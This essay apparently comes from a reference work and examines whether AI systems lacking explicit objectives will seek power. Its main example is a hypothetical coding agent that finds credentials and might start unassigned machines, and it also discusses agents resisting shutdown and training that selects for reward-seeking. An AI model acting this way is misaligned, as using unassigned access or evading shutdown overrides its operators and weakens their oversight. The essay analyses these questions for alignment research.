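# Predicting Power-Seeking in AI Systems That Have No Explicit Objective

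## AI systems with no explicit objective

In writing on artificial intelligence, power-seeking is behaviour that gains or keeps power, and power is the range of outcomes a system can bring about. A system gains power when it acquires money, computers or passwords, and loses it when it is shut down. Since the late 2000s, several researchers have argued that capable AI systems will tend to seek power whatever their designers built them for, because power helps with almost any goal. This argument depends on the system having a goal. Many AI systems now in use, including language models, act capably even though nobody wrote a goal into them or can point to the part of the network that holds one. Researchers disagree about how much of the prediction holds for these systems.

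In a hypothetical case, a company runs a language model as a coding agent, a program that reads files, writes code and runs it with little supervision. An engineer asks it to repair some failing software overnight. In the configuration files, the agent finds credentials that would let it start twenty more machines on the company's account. It has no instructions about whether to use them. The question is whether it will start the extra machines, which would let it test far more repairs before morning.

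### Utility functions and policies

Decision theory has the most exact account of what it is to have a goal. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that higher numbers mark preferred outcomes. Since an agent is seldom sure which outcome an act will lead to, the theory ranks acts by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

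Here the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If getting wet is instead worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and walking without it in the sun 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. Predicting a choice under uncertainty therefore requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order.

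A companion entry on rival theories, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and a rule for combining them. It also describes an old disagreement over whether utility is a real quantity in the agent, such as strength of desire. Some philosophers think it is, while others treat utility only as a convenient way to represent the agent's preferences and think nothing inside the agent need correspond to it. The difference rarely matters in practice for people, but it does for machines, because engineers can sometimes inspect their internals.

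A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what a system has observed to what it does. Every system that acts has a policy, even a program that always plays the first legal chess move on a numbered list. An objective is separable if one can tell it apart from the system's beliefs and from its way of choosing. An objective is explicit if it is a distinct part of the system that one can read, and can change without changing the rest.

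### A chess engine, a decision transformer and a language model

Chess programs show what an explicit objective looks like. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed scoring a position by a formula. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, so that its loss outweighs everything else, and each weak pawn subtracts half a point. For each available move, a separate search procedure finds the reply that leaves the lowest score, on the assumption that the opponent will choose it. The program then plays the move for which that lowest score is highest. In Shannon's small illustration, the lowest scores after three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first. The search uses the scores regardless of the reasons behind them, so reversing every sign in the formula would make the same search play to lose.

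This does not require a handwritten formula. In 2020, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced that users of Stockfish, a leading free chess engine, could change a setting to replace the handcrafted formula with a neural network inside the same search. The network raised the engine's chess rating by about 90 points. The developers removed the handcrafted formula altogether in Stockfish 16.1. Nobody now writes down what a queen is worth in Stockfish, but the engine still has one part that scores positions and another that searches.

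However, a program can play chess well without an explicit objective. Shannon also considered a "dictionary" that lists every possible position, about 10^43 of them, with the correct move for each. It would be impossible to build, but it would play perfectly, and its entries would contain only positions and moves, with no objective written anywhere.

A decision transformer is a similar system that can be built. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) recasts reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions, as a prediction problem. The paper turns records of past behaviour into sequences that list, for each step, the total reward still to come, the situation and the action taken. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict the actions. To use it, an operator enters the desired total reward. The transformer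 outputs an action that would go with that total, the program subtracts whatever reward arrives, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest example, the task was to reach one point in a network of paths in as few steps as possible, and the training records contained only random walks. When prompted with the highest attainable totals, the system produced shortest paths.

It also did well on harder tasks. Chen and colleagues report an average score of 74.7 on nine datasets of simulated walking and running, where an expert scores 100. A leading method that estimates the long-run value of each action averaged 63.9, and plain imitation averaged 46.4. On the Atari game Qbert, the approach did much worse than the value-estimating method. It has weaknesses, but it is competent and stores no utility function.

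The requested total is like an objective in that the operator can read it and change it. But it is an input, not part of the network, and a request for 90 points does not specify what earns points. Whatever the network has learned about that is spread through its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, along with everything else it has learned. The network also does not compare acts by how well they serve the request. A commenter on the essay *On Goal-Models* notes that a decision transformer does not reliably pick the act most likely to bring about the requested result, because its predictions include assumptions about how later acts will go.

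The coding agent is an example of a third type of system. Developers first train a language model to predict text, adjusting its weights so that it gives more probability to the words that come next. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The result is a policy that maps text to text. Each stage had an objective, in the sense of a quantity that the training algorithm worked to increase or decrease, but that quantity was part of the algorithm rather than the network, so developers can keep the network and discard the grader when training ends.

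### Why the training reward is not thereby a goal

A model trained with reward does not necessarily have reward as its goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized for from what it optimizes. A bottle cap, for example, is optimized to keep water in the bottle but does not optimize anything itself. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A trained network might be an optimizer in this sense, but its objective would be whatever did well in training, which can differ from the reward. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the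 same reward there, so finding out which one the agent has learned would require a maze with a blue door and some other red object.

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes a network by strengthening whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot drops rubbish in a bin. If computations about rubbish led the robot to do this, the button press strengthens a disposition concerning rubbish. It strengthens a disposition concerning the button only if computations about the button were already steering the robot. One objection is that training selects for high reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward, and that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness.

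*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by contrast, describes training as a search for a policy that maximizes expected future reward. This description is fair and compatible with Turner's, because knowing that training searches for a high-scoring policy doesn't tell us how the policy it finds works internally. For this reason, Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) treats the claim that a given kind of training produces a reward-seeker as a substantive hypothesis that the training set-up does not settle.

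Some models may well seek reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took successive snapshots of an OpenAI model during reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then measured how far the copies' code followed the grader's preferences. The gap grew from early to late snapshots, but stayed near zero in comparisons that left out the grader. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes the grader rewards. It also counts against treating such models as reward-seeking by definition, since reward-seeking could not then have grown during training.

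### Instrumental convergence

The debate began with a prediction about instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so nearly any way of staying on is better by its own standard. It would also play better with more computing power, energy and time.

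Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual name and wording. The thesis is that several instrumental values would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in most situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often promote that goal later if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't value its existence for its own sake. Agents with modest goals may also seek resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recount them, if using them had no downside for it.

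Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines the idea more carefully. A feature of strategies, such as acquiring resources, is convergent if, for the great majority of goals (90 per cent, as an arbitrary threshold), the best strategy the agent can find includes it. For each of those goals, a strategy that acquires resources has to beat every strategy that doesn't, not just doing nothing. Some goals will be exceptions, such as a small bounded task combined with a penalty for side effects.

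All these statements are about agents that have final goals. The sentence in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) begins "If your goal is to play good chess". In the talk, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal, whether it uses neural networks or theorem provers. On this account, early systems might have goals "buried" in an algorithm, which they would later make explicit as they improved themselves, but they would have goals from the start. Bostrom holds that one may predict some aspects of a superintelligence's behaviour while knowing virtually nothing about its final goals. We can do this for an agent whose goal is unknown by considering the possible goals and seeing what most of them recommend, but this method doesn't apply to an agent that has no goal. In later formal work, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive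 for trained agents* (2023) extends earlier theorems to trained systems, but it still assumes, among other things, that the agent learns a goal in training.

Suppose the coding agent had a utility function that assigned 10 to working software by morning and 0 to failure, and its chance of success was 0.6 on its own machine and 0.9 with the twenty others. Starting the other machines would have an expected utility of 9, against 6 for leaving them alone, so the agent would start them. If the function also subtracted 5 for using machines that nobody had assigned, the 9 would fall to 4 and the agent would leave them alone. Both predictions depend on numbers that a language model does not store in any place where we could look them up. Some writers think that competence alone implies something close enough to such numbers, because an agent whose choices fit no consistent set of preferences will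 waste resources.

The argument does not apply to a system without a goal, but such a system may still show the behaviour. Arbital describes two ways a system could come to acquire computing power. The first is that it might understand that it is a program and that programs achieve more on more hardware. The second requires no plan or final goal. Something the system does during training might lead its developers to give it more hardware, and if its results then improve, training might reinforce whatever it did.

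### What one may try to predict

The question of whether we can predict what an AI system will do combines at least four separate ones, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

- The exact act: which command the agent will issue next. Greater ability tends to make this harder. As Arbital points out, anyone who could name each move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue.
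- The outcome: that the software will work by morning, or that Deep Blue will win. One can be confident of this without knowing a single move, given a known goal and enough skill.
- A tendency across many systems: of a thousand coding agents from different developers, all of which find the same credentials, how many start the machines.
- The acts one can rule out. Some exclusions rest on ability, since an agent without credentials will not start the machines whatever is going on inside it. Others rest on a goal, as when one rules out that a strong chess engine will give away its queen for nothing.

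Instrumental convergence mainly concerns whether agents tend to seek power. Bostrom claims that agents would pursue the convergent values, but explicitly does not claim that anyone could foresee their particular actions. Even a tendency that holds for most possible goals may not hold for most of the agents that companies train. Arbital accordingly treats convergence as a property of the whole space of possible agents, not as a forecast of what will happen in any particular laboratory. Applying it to a thousand actual coding agents, or to the one with the credentials, requires a further premise about how such agents come to be the way they are.

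## The view that competence alone makes power-seeking predictable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hold that a system able to do difficult things in the real world will behave as though it has goals, whatever its internals look like. Instrumental convergence would then apply to it as it does to any agent with a goal. Omohundro reached much the same conclusion from economic theory, and Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, defends a weaker version. If they are right, we can predict that a system will seek power without finding a utility function inside it.

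### Predicting the outcome without the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes the position of someone who is sure that Deep Blue will win at chess but can't predict its next move. The term comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about a human with amplified intelligence.

Suppose someone playing against Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its legal moves at every turn. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the player has no idea which is best, the player could give each one 5 per cent. RandomBlue is an imaginary opponent that picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The player has the same expectations about either opponent's next move, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

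Deep Blue and RandomBlue differ in what a surprising move implies. If Deep Blue makes a move to which the player gave a 1 per cent chance, the player should become more pessimistic, because Deep Blue's search rated that move above all the others and has probably found something the player missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered. The player can assign both opponents the same move probabilities but different chances of winning only because nobody can calculate far enough ahead in chess. Someone who could trace every continuation would have to assign the same chances of winning to opponents with the same move probabilities.

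A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects, correctly, that a patient person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper. This would take far too long to be useful. Developers can more practically predict what a coding agent will do by running a copy and watching it, but only in situations they have thought to set up.

A more serious limitation is that everyone knows Deep Blue selects its moves to win, so the example doesn't show that skill alone lets us predict an outcome. When nobody knows a system's goal, Arbital suggests inferring one from the consequences of its past acts. If a short description covers those consequences, we can treat it as the system's goal and expect similar consequences in future.

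Arbital also argues that we can sometimes recognise a system's methods before we know its goal. In its example, explorers find a giant alien machine with metal pipes, which suggest parts that must keep their shape, and superconducting cables, which suggest an efficient way to carry electricity. The explorers could reasonably conclude that something intelligent built the machine and had a use for energy. Almost any large project needs energy, so they could conclude this without knowing what the machine was for.

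Yudkowsky discussed the same kind of inference in an earlier essay, *Recognizing intelligence* (2008), where a commenter objected that nobody can identify intelligent work without knowing what the environment would produce on its own. This seems right, but we do know a good deal about what computers and networks do when nobody is directing them. The bigger problem is that the inference runs in the wrong direction. The explorers infer a purpose from an energy network, whereas a forecaster wants to infer from an AI system's competence that it will gather resources.

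### Measuring steering in bits

To say that a system steers towards an outcome without looking for a goal inside it, we need some way to recognise steering from the outside. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a measure based on how improbable a result would be if nothing had steered towards it. One ranks all the possible outcomes by preference and counts those at least as good as the outcome that occurred. If there are N equally likely outcomes and n of them are at least that good, the optimization power in bits is:

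OP = log₂(N / n)

Hitting the best of 1,024 outcomes counts as 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Hitting the second best of eight counts as log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. If only one in 1,024 random sets of edits would repair the failing software, a coding agent that repairs it has exerted 10 bits.

This measure depends on a goal, because the ranking is itself a goal. If we rank the same night's outcomes by how many machines the agent was running, the agent might score zero. An observer who chooses the ranking afterwards can also make any result look impressive. Any sequence of thirty fair coin flips has a probability of one in 2³⁰, so a ranking that puts the observed sequence first gives it 30 bits.

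Yudkowsky anticipated this problem. He answers that a hypothesis about what a mind wants is justified only if it shortens the total description of events. There is no reason to suppose that anything wanted the sequence of coin flips, because specifying the sequence takes as much information as the hypothesis saves. With an unknown system, the observer uses some of the evidence to infer its preferences, some more to infer its power, and then checks whether the two together predict the rest. The result is an as-if goal, which we ascribe to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour, whatever is inside. The measure therefore does bring in a goal, but one that an observer can test. It would not help with a system whose behaviour nobody has observed yet.

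The measure also needs a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the simple count with the probability of doing at least as well by default, for instance if the agent did nothing. One commenter on that essay argues that finding the right default is most of the problem. The commenter imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The measure gives far more bits for pressing the first. Another reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's original essay, asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth, which also lets people achieve improbable things. This matters for predicting power-seeking because a high score may reflect power that a system already has. A coding agent with administrator credentials, for example, would score more bits than an equally skilled agent without them.

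### Robust convergence

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without using a preference ranking. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed. Flint's simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly reducing the error. If someone changes the guess to 3 halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. Similarly, a team of builders with a blueprint will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

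The target set is a fact about where the system ends up, so it need not correspond to anything stored inside. There may not even be a part that does the steering. A tree grows towards its full size, and continues to do so after losing branches, but we can't divide it into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes. Flint's definition also allows for degrees. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any starting point, but a barrier will stop it. Add a robot that lifts the ball over barriers, and the combined system reaches the same target despite many more kinds of interference. (Flint separately considers how small a change would redirect a system to a different target, a property that matters for theorems about power-seeking.)

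One could apply this to the coding agent by deleting a file at midnight, slowing down the network, or changing a setting, then checking whether the software still works by morning. If it usually does, the agent and its machine together form an optimizing system whose target is working software. If they reach that target even when someone tries to switch the agent off, the agent is avoiding shutdown, which is power-seeking.

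Flint's proposal comes closer than the other to describing steering without assuming a goal. The observer has to decide which disturbances to try and how small the target set must be, but the rest depends on the system's behaviour. However, the definition does not connect steering with competence. Flint counts a neural network that identifies faces in photographs as an AI system but not as an optimizing system, while a ball in a valley is an optimizing system with no competence. Being good at something therefore doesn't show that a system steers, and Yudkowsky and others need an argument that links competence to steering.

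### The coherence argument

The oldest such argument concerns coherence, the degree to which a system's choices fit one consistent set of preferences. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. About to receive a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to switch to pineapple, then accepts free switches from pineapple to onion and from onion back to mushroom. The person now has the original slice and one penny less. Philosophers call this a money pump, because the cycle can be repeated to extract more money. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings would avoid the loss, so the argument doesn't show which topping anyone should prefer.

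Inconsistent rates of exchange cause similar losses. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange:

| Trade | Apples | Oranges | Apples per orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 | – |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | 3 |

She ends up with three fewer apples and the same number of oranges. If she values apples at all, she would have done better not to trade. Yudkowsky claims more generally that if no consistent set of relative values fits an agent's trades, some other set of trades would have given it more of something it values and no less of anything else. He then extends the reasoning to uncertain outcomes, where agents that avoid such losses have to weigh utilities by numbers that behave like probabilities, which gives expected utility.

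This is relevant to systems without an explicit objective because the values need not be stored anywhere. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If he succeeds, his decisions will look as though he puts a consistent price on a life, even if he finds the idea offensive. If he approves everything that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000, and has no options in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his decisions equally well, and there is no fact about which one he is using. Similarly, a coding agent that spends 20 machine-hours on one repair but refuses to spend 2 on another, equally valuable one could achieve more by moving hours from the first to the second. If developers train that waste out of it, it will behave as though it placed a consistent value on computing time.

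Omohundro concludes from the same mathematics that an agent is open to exploitation if it doesn't behave as if it maximizes expected utility. He means that the agent would lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own standards. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay by a critic, sets out the reasoning as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that agents that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to choose strategies that are worse than some available alternative. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents won't choose such strategies. The conclusion is that sufficiently advanced agents can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

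Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. He replies that people may be unable to detect the inconsistencies of a much more capable system, in which case it will look coherent to them. This is plausible, but it only concerns what people can notice. A system could waste resources in ways too subtle for us to see and still not be steering towards anything in particular.

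### Grace's weaker claim

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that incoherent agents waste resources, which creates pressure toward coherence, though she does not claim that advanced AI systems must be coherent. Agents may revise their own preferences in response, and developers may select for agents that waste less. Coherent agents may also outcompete incoherent ones.

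Grace's example is an assistant that offers $5 a week for its user's gym membership. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than the first offer, and can't attend the classes that justified the upgrade. An outside observer could insist that the assistant wanted this sequence of deals. Rohin Shah had objected to the coherence argument on these grounds, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace answers that coherence depends on what happens inside the assistant. If it internally prefers a better membership and saving money, but weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, it is incoherent however its behaviour looks, and it has a reason to change.

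Grace expects the change to make systems more goal-directed, meaning that we could better predict their behaviour by assuming it serves a given goal. A system that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to come to prefer some elaborate sequence of purchases. It will behave much as before but waste less, and because its actions no longer undo one another, it will move the world further in some direction. She compares it to a company that stops cycling through three chief executives with different plans.

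It is unclear how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the primary author, lists conditions for it to change an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. Grace points out that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also accepts that the argument doesn't obviously apply to a system that has behavioral tendencies but no preferences. A language model might be such a system. Even so, its developers have preferences, and they will tend to retrain an agent that wastes their money. This seems to be the most realistic way for the pressure to reach the coding agent, but it pushes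 the agent towards whatever the developers notice and pay for.

### Wanting as a kind of behaviour

In their more recent work, Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on theorems about preferences. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) uses "want" to describe only behaviour. According to an online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI system wants an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it has anything like human desires. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they note that Deep Blue had no passion for chess. A human player who lost all desire to win would play badly, but Deep Blue found winning moves by a method that didn't require desire.

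Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a thermostat, which keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather but will run the heater indefinitely if its thermometer sticks at 67°F. Their next example is the digger wasp, which drags a cricket to the entrance of its burrow, goes inside to inspect, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He reported repeating this forty times. In another colony, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Its behaviour was more like that of an animal with a purpose, though Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what happened in its brain.

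Yudkowsky and Soares expect any process that selects for success, including evolution and AI training, to favour systems that plan, because planning makes them more flexible. A driver who has learned the map can plan a new route when a road is closed, while one who has only memorised a list of turns cannot. The map is a world model, an internal representation of how one's actions affect the world, and a system that plans uses such a model to search for actions with good results. The shift towards planning can be gradual, since even a little planning helps.

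Soares applies this to long projects in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. A long project will run into obstacles nobody planned for. A system that switched to a new target at each obstacle would never finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to some target. MIRI goes further and describes solving long-horizon problems as essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. When Soares wrote, AI systems were poor at long projects and showed little sign of wanting anything, and he regarded these as aspects of the same fact. AI systems have since become much better at long tasks, so on his account they should now show more goal-oriented behaviour.

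Soares adds that the target need not be the one the developers trained for, just as evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who want food, warmth and friends. On this view, we can infer from a system's competence that it has some as-if goal, but not which one. That is enough for the instrumental convergence argument, which applies to most goals. Soares thinks such a system would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

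### The prediction for the coding agent

On this view, a coding agent competent enough to work through a night of unexpected failures will probably start the twenty machines, or get more computing power some other way, unless its target gives it a reason not to. Omohundro expects the same of the chess robot, and adds in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that it would want money for chess books and tutors.

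The prediction applies only to agents with certain abilities. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an AI system would try to avoid being switched off if it chose actions for their consequences across many different domains and knew general facts about its own situation, such as that it runs on hardware and stops when the hardware does. Deep Blue met neither condition. It played chess expertly but would have done nothing to prevent someone from unplugging it, because its search covered only chess positions. A language model can describe its own hardware and explain what the credentials are for, so the coding agent at least has the relevant knowledge, though that knowledge may not guide what it does.

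Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that competence in general leads an agent to steer towards lasting outcomes. If the agent keeps returning to the target of working software, whatever goes wrong during the night, it has a reason to start more machines before morning, but not to keep the credentials for later or resist shutdown once the software works. The next evening another engineer will give it a different task, which it may pursue just as stubbornly. If wanting is only the ability to get past obstacles to a result, then competence at long tasks brings wanting almost by definition, but the wanting may last no longer than the task.

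Soares admits that his argument is vague and that the connection seems nearly tautological to him. His main evidence for something more lasting is that humans developed enduring desires. But evolution selected directly for organisms that stayed alive and gathered resources, because the others left fewer descendants. Training an AI on repairs that end by morning does not obviously select for anything similar.

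## The view that nothing follows without knowing the goal

Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, who work on AI safety, and the philosophers Adam Bales, Elliott Thornley and David Thorstad reject the inference from competence to power-seeking. They accept that agents with certain goals would have reason to gather resources, but they don't think we can infer from a system's competence alone that it has such a goal or will act on one.

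### Every policy maximises some utility function

The coherence argument concludes that a capable system will behave as if it maximised expected utility. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that this is true of every system and so tells us nothing. Take any policy, and let h be the history of everything that has happened so far and a an action. Then define:

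U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy maximises U because it scores 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from it scores less. If the coding agent would start the twenty machines when it finds the credentials, U gives 1 to starting them, and if it would leave them alone, U gives 1 to that instead. Knowing that the agent maximises some utility function therefore doesn't help us predict whether it will start the machines.

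Shah gives three examples of systems that maximise utility in this sense without seeming to want anything: a robot that only twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a table of randomly chosen actions. Nobody could run a money pump on them, and it is hard to say what would count as a loss for them. Shah answers the objection that none of them is intelligent by saying that a system could contain an excellent model of the world and not use it to choose actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but we infer that from what we know about builders and can't derive it from the system's intelligence.

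We can't write down the utility function U without already knowing what the policy does after every history, so U is at least as complicated as the policy. The essay *Against Instrumental Convergence* makes this point and infers that nothing simple follows from the existence of such functions. In Shannon's chess formula, by contrast, a few numbers guide the program's choices in a huge range of positions. Shah accepts that a system with an explicit utility function would probably pursue goals, since an explicit function has to be fairly simple.

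A commenter on *Against Instrumental Convergence* replies that a utility function may not be necessary, because any program that reasons backwards from a desired result to the steps that lead to it could discover that power is a useful step. The essay's author answers that a planner's search may be confined to chess moves. Deep Blue's search was confined in this way, but a coding agent can consider anything it can type into a command line.

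### Whether a goal gives the best prediction

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's construction but thinks we should ask whether a utility function is the best way to predict the system. A program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world, worked out the consequences of every possible movement and picked the one that maximises U would be much longer and no more accurate. A chess program, by contrast, is usually easier to predict by asking what we would do to win than by working through its code by hand. Fernandez calls a system goal-directed if supposing that it has a goal gives the most efficient prediction, and expects most such systems to seek computing power and protect themselves. Yudkowsky similarly holds that ascribing a goal to a system must shorten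 the description of events.

Shah replied that this proves too much. Many people without technical training can best predict their laptops by supposing that the laptops want something, but they needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection if "best" means best for a particular person, but a weaker one if it means the shortest program, which depends much less on who is predicting.

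Another commenter objected on more practical grounds that we can't tell whether a goal best predicts a proposed system's behavior without working out how the system behaves and comparing that with what the goal implies. If we could work out how it behaves, we could check directly whether it seeks power. Fernandez's test is more useful for a system that people can observe before it meets a new situation.

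### Preferences about states and histories

We could also make the coherence argument informative by restricting which utility functions count. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo considers functions that assign values only to states, meaning snapshots of the world at one moment. His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. This wastes $150 if only the traveller's location and money matter, but if whole histories matter, the traveller may like going round in circles.

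Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires utilities to be about states, and that many reasonable aims are not. For example, an author might want someone to read her book in every one of the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world could show whether she had succeeded, because the records might be lost or false. Similarly, a coding agent might aim to repair the software using only machines assigned to it. Two nights could end with identical working software even if the agent had used unassigned machines on one of them.

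The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state. He is older, has new memories and may be sunburnt. We ignore these differences because we know what people usually care about, but the theorems give no basis for doing so. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in his definitions, though he still stood by the broad argument.

One reviewer of Shah's essay objected that coherence theorems tell us something once we specify what counts as a resource, since even a bacterium looking for food has to use limited resources efficiently. Shah agreed, and also agreed that the theorems tell us something if we know what a system would do in situations that never arose. For example, we might find that it would choose result A over result B when offered the pair in one way, but B over A when offered the pair in another way, and no ranking of results would fit both choices.

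However, Shah was criticising an argument that starts from intelligence alone, and we can't infer any of this just from knowing that a system is intelligent. We know more about the coding agent. Computing time is an obvious resource for it, and its developers can run copies of it in situations they invent. A coherence argument about this agent could therefore have some content, but that content would depend on what the developers found.

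### Bales on exploitation

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the whole argument from coherence to prediction. Harris, in *Summary*, breaks it down into three claims:

1. AI will avoid exploitation.
2. Avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility.
3. We can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility.

Exploitation here means a guaranteed loss through a money pump. Bales rejects all three claims.

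He grants that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, which is one source of the pressure towards coherence that Grace describes. But he doubts that this will remove every exploitable preference. Company boards face strong competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Presumably either these cycles do little harm in practice or majority voting has benefits that make up for them.

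Exploitable preferences matter less if there is nobody who knows about them, wants to exploit them and is able to. An agent can also lose resources through ordinary events without being exploited, but Bales thinks this justifies only limited protection. Full consistency would also require an impractical amount of computation if the agent represents the world in detail, and developers could put the same effort into other abilities. Bales finds plausible the weaker claim that AI systems will come closer to maximising expected utility, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

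The claim that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility has a more definite flaw. An agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions will behave as if it maximises expected utility. Under one of these conditions, continuity, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must give up a guaranteed B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C is small enough.

Suppose the coding agent prefers working software to broken software, and broken software to a deleted customer database. It might leave the software broken rather than accept any chance of deleting the database, however small. Utilities of 10, 0 and −1,000,000 for the three outcomes don't describe this agent, because with those utilities it should accept a one-in-a-million risk. No other ordinary numbers would describe it either. Such an agent will pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but it gets a lower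 risk for its money, so it has not suffered a guaranteed loss. Bales concludes that avoiding exploitation doesn't require continuity.

### Incomplete preferences

Another of the four conditions is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that money pumps don't establish this condition either. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A utility function can't represent this, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, the egg plus a dollar would have more.

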